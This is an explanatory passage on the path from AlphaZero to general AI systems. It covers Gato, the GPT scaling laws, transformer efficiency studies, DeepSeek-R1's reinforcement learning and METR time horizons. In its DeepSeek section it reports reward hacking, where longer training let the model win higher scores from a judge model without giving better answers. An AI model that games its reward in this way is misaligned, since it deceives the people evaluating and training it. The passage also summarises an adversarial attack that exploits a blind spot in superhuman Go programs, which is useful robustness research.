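DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The same general algorithm could produce a chess player, a Go player or a *Pac-Man* player, but no single player could play all three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess network could not even take a Go position as input, because the two games use grids of different sizes that hold different information.

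AlphaZero's designers made the training method general, rather than any one trained system, by removing assumptions about Go. Training started from random parameters for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi. Someone would have had to set up the training again for each new game.

DeepMind tried the opposite approach with Gato, introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). One network with one set of parameters handled 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of symbols, then trained a transformer to predict the next output. Gato learned by copying recorded behaviour rather than by self-play, and much of that behaviour came from specialist systems that had each learned one task.

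Gato scored at least half as well as the expert on over 450 of its tasks. But it reached average human scores on only 23 Atari games, while MuZero's separate networks did so on 51.

Gato showed that one network can hold many skills, but it provided much weaker evidence that learning one skill helps with the next. Its designers left four tasks out of training, then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each. Experience on other tasks helped with some of the four, but gave no clear benefit on the Atari game *Boxing*, which looks very different from the training data.

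*RoboCat* (2023), a successor to Gato for robot arms, followed Gato's training procedure. Its developers trained it on 240 tasks, then adapted it to 13 more using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each. They also added a step in which the adapted versions could practise by themselves and generate more data for the next round of general training. People still chose the tasks and demonstrated them first.

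### Beating superhuman Go programs

Results against strong opponents can also overstate how well a program has mastered a single game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, a leading Go program that learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

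The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing good Go. In its best-known method, it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use this method without a computer's help and consistently beat superhuman programs with it. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

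A likely explanation is that the network gets little training on such positions, because a strong player has no reason to aim for them in self-play. However, versions of KataGo remained vulnerable even after such positions were added to their training to counter the attack.

"Superhuman" here meant winning against opponents who play normally. That is enough for most purposes in Go, where the worst outcome is a lost game. It is a weaker guarantee for a system that must deal with people looking for its mistakes, or with situations its training never covered.

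### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. According to Yudkowsky (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson had expected architecture to matter less than accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this because it was stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it from a few simple parts.

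Yudkowsky also pointed out that Go programs took only about two years to go from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He had expected sudden progress mainly from programs redesigning themselves, but this progress happened without that. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but noted that people had taken centuries to learn to play it well.

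Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected a system as broad as the world economy to need that complexity too. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broad systems turned out to be, and that one narrow system provided little.

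Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge held up better than his opponent's, at least in games with known rules. His opponent's point about breadth also held up well for this line of systems. Two years later, MuZero learned to play without being given the rules, but DeepMind still had to train it again for each game.

In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it could also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models built with a simple, standard architecture and a great deal of computing power. These models are a better test of Hanson's view because they are much broader than a Go program. Their simple architecture supports Yudkowsky's argument, but they also lend some support to Hanson's because they learn from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had discarded.

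### SIMA 2 and Silver's new company

Google DeepMind's more recent game-playing agents start from a language model. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that acts in many three-dimensional virtual worlds. The agent is built on Gemini, the company's large language model, so it can follow instructions, discuss its goals and draw on general knowledge from pretraining. It came much closer to human performance than its predecessor did, and it could also act in games it had not trained on. AlphaZero lacked this transfer between games, but much of the agent's transfer probably comes from Gemini's pretraining rather than from playing.

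When SIMA 2 teaches itself in a new world, Gemini also proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. This lets the agent improve in worlds with no winner or points. But Gemini's judgment is less certain than a game's rules, and an agent that trains on mistaken scores will learn the wrong thing.

David Silver led the research on AlphaGo. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the methods DeepMind used for games. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for what Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, called a self-learning AI. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was valued at $5 billion.

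Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, described the company as an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners" that use reinforcement learning. Silver is betting that a system can become general through its own experience, without starting from a pretrained language model. This extends his 2017 argument that human examples may limit what a system can learn.

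Enough experience is hard to get outside games, because a computer can rarely simulate and score other tasks as exactly. Training a system to design drugs this way would mean waiting weeks for the results of many experiments, or relying on a simulator that might be wrong. Mathematics and programming are easier because a computer can check many of the answers, and developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models in both.

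## How text prediction became a general skill in the GPT models

Text prediction doesn't need the simulator and score that self-play requires, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. The model guesses the next word in a document, and training compares that guess with the actual word. This is a narrow task, and phone keyboards have done a simple version of it for years. Yet OpenAI's early GPT models, which trained on almost nothing else, could also translate, answer questions and add numbers.

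### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average, over the whole training text, of

loss = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it).

Suppose a model has read "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

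A model can reduce this loss by learning to translate or do arithmetic, though the formula mentions neither. If a page reads "48 plus 76 is 124", a model that can predict only that the sum of two such numbers comes next might spread its probability evenly over some 200 possible totals, for a loss of about 5.3. A model that can add would have a loss near zero. Being able to answer the questions lowers the loss on a quiz page, and being able to translate into French lowers it on an English phrase followed by "which in French is". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists several such examples from its training text, including a man's remark that he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better.

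"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, also gives a more formal argument. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), and ordinary language can express both the task and the input. Training a translation program on the sequence "translate to French, English text, French text" minimizes the same loss as training a language model, but counts it only on the French text. So a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.

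This is true of a perfect predictor, but real models are far from perfect. In small preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples. One likely reason is that sums and translations are rare in ordinary text. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only a few millionths, and a small model can lower it more by learning grammar.

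### GPT-2

Researchers had trained most earlier language models on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was a main reason the models' abilities were narrow. For GPT-2 they collected WebText, about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least a few upvotes. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters.

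OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot, which means without any training on the test's task. GPT-2 beat the previous best result in text prediction on seven of eight standard datasets. On questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. That score equalled or beat those of three of the four comparison systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 example questions.

GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks, including summarization and translation. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after a news article. The summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, but they scored clearly worse without the cue, so the model had learned what "TL;DR:" means. In translation from French, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that also learned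 without paired translations scored 33.5. Surprisingly, GPT-2 could translate at all, even though the researchers had filtered non-English pages out of its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than such systems normally trained on.

GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, but its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, got less than 1%. Results on many tasks improved steadily with size. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), this improvement led OpenAI to train a much larger model.

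### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A prompt might contain twenty English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence for the model to translate. The model's parameters stay the same, so whatever it learns from the examples is gone when the next prompt begins. The paper compared prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

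| Task | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Removing stray characters from inside a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples can help in two different ways. In the last-word test, GPT-3 could already predict text, and the examples mainly showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. In the stray-character test, which turned "succession" into something like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", GPT-3 could hardly recover the original word until it saw examples. Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to be in the training text, so the model seemed to be learning it from the examples, but they couldn't be certain. They deliberately left open how often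 GPT-3 learned something new and how often it recognized a pattern from training. By Chollet's definition, only learning something new would show much intelligence.

Larger models made better use of examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 tests, scores rose steadily with size when the prompt contained no examples, and faster when it contained many.

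Arithmetic improved more abruptly. Given examples, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right about half the time. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about 10% of the five-digit ones. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions, so GPT-3 had not memorized the answers. Many of its errors came from failing to carry a 1. It had evidently learned only part of a method for adding, since a person who knows the whole method wouldn't drop from 80% to 10% when the numbers get two digits longer.

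GPT-3 also acquired some of the common sense that Lenat's staff had spent decades typing into Cyc. It scored 88.6% on the original Winograd schemas, the common-sense sentences in the easier Metaculus question. On a harder version it scored 77.7%, against 94% for people. Its abilities in 2020 were broad but very uneven. It beat the average college applicant on SAT analogy questions, 65% to 57%, but did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, however the researchers phrased the question.

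Some test questions also appeared in the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them beforehand, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that the effect was small on most tests and marked or withheld the results where it might be larger.

### What later training added

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from doing what someone asks. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news article to continue, it often wrote replies, as if the opening were a tweet. They had to put three complete articles in the prompt to make the format clear.

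Developers later fixed this with more training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on many requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Users could then ask for what they wanted. GPT-3's results show that much of the breadth was there before this extra training, but users needed some skill to get at it.

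The most recent stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, was probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

### Scaling laws

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture, so the difference between them came almost entirely from size, data and computation. Months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how much each of these matters. When data and training time are plentiful, they found, a transformer with N parameters has a loss of about

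L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Each doubling of the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a 5% reduction. This pattern held over six orders of magnitude in model size. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss also followed a trend in training compute, and GPT-3 stayed close to that trend over a further hundredfold increase.

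A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not which abilities will come with a lower loss. A smooth loss curve also doesn't show that a model is becoming general. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar curves for transformers trained on random walks, which hop from point to point in a randomly generated network. A model that gets better at predicting these walks has learned only about the walks. The breadth of the GPT models must therefore owe a great deal to the text they were trained on.

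Kaplan and colleagues wrongly recommended using most extra computation for bigger models and little for more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla rule, the same computation would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

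### What the transformer contributed

All of these comparisons were between transformers. Measuring how much the transformer itself contributed requires training the kind of model it replaced, mainly the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A transformer can access every earlier token directly, and in training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once.

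Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a group based mostly at MIT, made this comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while investigating which inventions had made language-model training more efficient. An earlier estimate, based on hundreds of published models, put the gain from better methods at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could reach a given loss with 1/22,000 of the computation needed in 2012.

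The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each replaced one component with its older equivalent and measured how much more computation the model needed. A newer way of tracking word order cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that rescales numbers between layers cut it by a factor of 1.87, and a newer rule for updating the parameters cut it by a factor of 1.67. Several other changes had almost no effect.

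The gains were smaller still in combination. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but when the researchers reverted all four together, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare such tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

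Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gained a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Published estimates for improvements that were hard to test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

### Why small tests can mislead

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with C operations of training:

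- early transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents matter most here. The transformer's is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

| Transformer's training compute | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss with the same compute | Extra compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
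|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.12 | 7.24 | 1.4 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 5.26 | 14 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.43 | 4.02 | 130 times |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 3.23 | 1,300 times |

In the first row, the LSTM and the transformer are so close that a slightly better learning rate could reverse their order. Every thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by nearly ten, with no change to its design. With as much computation as GPT-3 used, the advantage on the same curves is a factor of about 4,000. An LSTM would have needed more than 10²⁷ operations to match a well-trained transformer of that scale, over ten times Forethought's figure for today's training runs.

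By contrast, the researchers treated the newer refinements as worth about the same at any size, because the exponent for a modern transformer was 0.093, close to the 0.089 for the early one.

Combining all this for the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. Switching to early transformers, sized as Kaplan and colleagues advised, accounts for a factor of 352. Adopting the Chinchilla balance of model size and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, accounts for another factor of 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88% of the total. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained a factor of only 20 in all, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

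It is hard to say how much of the GPT models' success came from the architecture and how much from scale, because each made the other more effective. Spending GPT-3's budget on an older architecture would have produced a much weaker model, and the transformer would have been only a modest improvement on the LSTM without that budget.

Results from one small model are weak evidence for or against a new design. A narrow win could be the start of a widening lead, or it could be one of the many refinements that never amount to more than a factor of 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs lose at small sizes and win at large ones. Measuring how an advantage changes with size requires testing both designs at several sizes and tuning the old one as carefully as the new one. Someone whose new design shows no advantage yet can't simply assume that one will appear at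 larger sizes, because most of the changes in this study had no advantage that grew with size.

The transformer also gives little reason to hope that a small model with a new design will match people at everything. It is the most successful new architecture in the field's recent history, but its advantage over earlier ones was smallest in small models.

### How far to trust the estimate

The largest estimates depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of their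 study put the total at more than 20,000 for the larger budgets of 2025. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain was much less sensitive to these variations than the total was.

The comparison may also have put the LSTM at an unnecessary disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap. One setting looks especially doubtful, because they trained the LSTMs by tracing errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers worked with passages of 128.

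The study takes some gains from other people's work instead of measuring them. One is the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The study assumes a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with scale, reaching 7 in one and 20 in the other. If those papers are right, the study understates how much depends on scale. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

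Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and excluded later versions, so their result does not show that recurrent networks in general scale badly. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM that some of them had helped to develop. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² operations per model, so they needed to extrapolate far less than Gundlach and colleagues did. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at every compute budget. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's attention needs four times as much when the text doubles in length. The computation saved can be used for a larger network. The transformer was probably the first design to make very large language models practical, but not the only one that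 could.

### The part played by data

Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms. Its best guess is that training has become ten times more efficient every year, which would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Yet the two models are not very different in design. Epoch AI also notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad exam despite using a similar amount of training compute.

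Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published transformer recipe and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Using the newest data was equivalent to having 12.0 times as much computation, and using the newest recipe was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, so the benefits overlapped here too.

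All the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment did not test the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect. Clean data may also matter less for large models, since they have room to store both useful and useless information.

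Their test may also have undervalued variety, which was central to Radford and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2. One of the collections, the Pile, mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on the much smaller set of Reddit-linked pages from 2019. But the researchers scored their models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions in English, which don't measure whether a model has learned to read a patent or write a program.

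## Reasoning models trained on mathematics and code

Pretraining made language models broadly capable, but they remained unreliable at problems that take many steps. Developers have since improved them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The rewards cover only a few subjects, yet the resulting models also draft contracts and analyse sales figures. If practice at algebra makes a model better at law, a narrow source of reward can help produce a general system; otherwise, developers need some way to score each kind of work separately.

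### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks with checkable outcomes, which removes the need for human feedback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) started with a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They gave it no worked solutions to copy, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. Silver had made the same argument about Go.

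The training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Attempts also earn a reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer, but nothing scores the reasoning itself.
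3. The program compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at that question, giving it an advantage A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. Limits on the size of each change keep the model from shifting too far at once.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

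The model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a right answer.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

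The answers also became much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. Nobody had trained it on examples of this behavior. The longer answers earned more reward because they were right more often.

R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. The pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this pretraining gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero shows that a model can improve its reasoning without copying solutions during reinforcement learning, although its pretraining text already contained many of them.

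### What improved besides mathematics

R1-Zero wrote poorly and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek built its successor, R1, in stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. It then trained the model to imitate a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with reinforcement learning on both. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, so the effect of the first round of reinforcement learning can be seen separately.

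| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before reasoning practice | R1 after reasoning practice | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Programming contests (percentile among people) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 96.3 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
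| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The reasoning practice added 15 points in mathematics and nearly 10 on the broad exam, where many questions also require reasoning. It made almost no difference to how well the model followed instructions. On open-ended requests, one score rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8. The gain on factual questions was probably a recovery, since R1-Zero had scored 30.3 before the readable examples lowered the score.

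R1 improved most on open-ended requests in the last stage of training, when DeepSeek directly rewarded it for handling them. The reward came from a second model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. DeepSeek collected those comparisons with ArenaHard's own judging prompt, which probably makes R1's gain on ArenaHard look larger than it was.

DeepSeek used these general rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps, the model tended to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Eurisko's rule H59 did something similar when it put its name on other rules' discoveries. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit than a model that grades an essay, which is why R1-Zero could train for 10,400 steps on mathematics and code.

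Checking answers also has to be quick. Guo and colleagues report that R1 improved little at software engineering because testing changes to a large program took so long that they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to train on subjects where no program can check the answer. The method rewards reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, so a chemistry explanation can be rewarded even if its wording differs from the textbook's. But someone still has to supply the reference answer, and a business plan or a novel doesn't have one.

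### Reinforcement and imitation

The DeepSeek results come from one family of models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the results hold more widely by testing more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, all strong at mathematics. The tests covered other reasoning tasks, such as coding, scientific questions and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

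Each model's Transferability Index is its relative improvement in another field divided by its relative improvement in mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rose by 50% and its coding score by 10%, its index for coding would be 20%. A negative index means that the model got worse at the other field. All the models did well in mathematics, but only some carried their gains over to other fields.

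These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions. The reinforcement learning version improved in other fields too, while the imitation version often lost general abilities.

The measurements suggest that this is because imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it wrote itself, so training mostly adjusts how often it uses methods it already has. Copying another model's solutions requires it to write in an unfamiliar way throughout, which can disturb abilities unrelated to mathematics.

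This is direct evidence of transfer, since none of the added training covered the other fields. But the effect depended on the training method, and the model tested was fairly small and had already been pretrained on text about those fields. The result does not show that training on mathematics can teach a model a field that was missing from its pretraining data.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

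If reinforcement learning mostly reuses what a model can already do, it might not add any abilities at all. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

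pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can make a model more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 16% for the base model. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model still solves only A, so it averages 50%, while the base model almost certainly solves both.

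Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than base models when each had one or a few attempts, but base models overtook them when each had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the pattern didn't come from one poor choice of method.

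Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Guessing is a much less likely explanation in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

Greater reliability is still useful to most users. A person with a legal question wants one good answer and has no program to pick the best of 256 attempts. But a system that tries to bootstrap itself by only getting more reliable at what it could already do will eventually run out of things to improve, as Eurisko did.

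The 2025 result describes the training methods of that time, and Yue and colleagues presented it as a sign that those methods had not reached the potential of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond what its base model can do if it is trained with a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. This could help when all 16 attempts in a group fail. A model that never solves a ten-step problem may learn to solve five-step ones first, and then solve the longer problem often enough to learn from it.

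Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. DeepSeek used it to make much smaller models that reason well. So a modest model can gain abilities it would have trouble finding by itself, but it needs a stronger model to imitate. The experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests that a model may also lose some of its breadth through imitation.

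### How long a task a model can complete

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks mainly software work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

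METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would average two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simple form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of just under seven hours.

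The human time measures how difficult a task is, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project beforehand. An employee who works with the same code every day could often finish much sooner. METR therefore compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's normal day of work.

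The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, repeated the analysis with different assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

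A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

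METR has also had trouble finding tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most come with a program that scores the result. They resemble the problems used in reinforcement learning, so models may do better on them than on other work of the same length. METR has found that time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length. Horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

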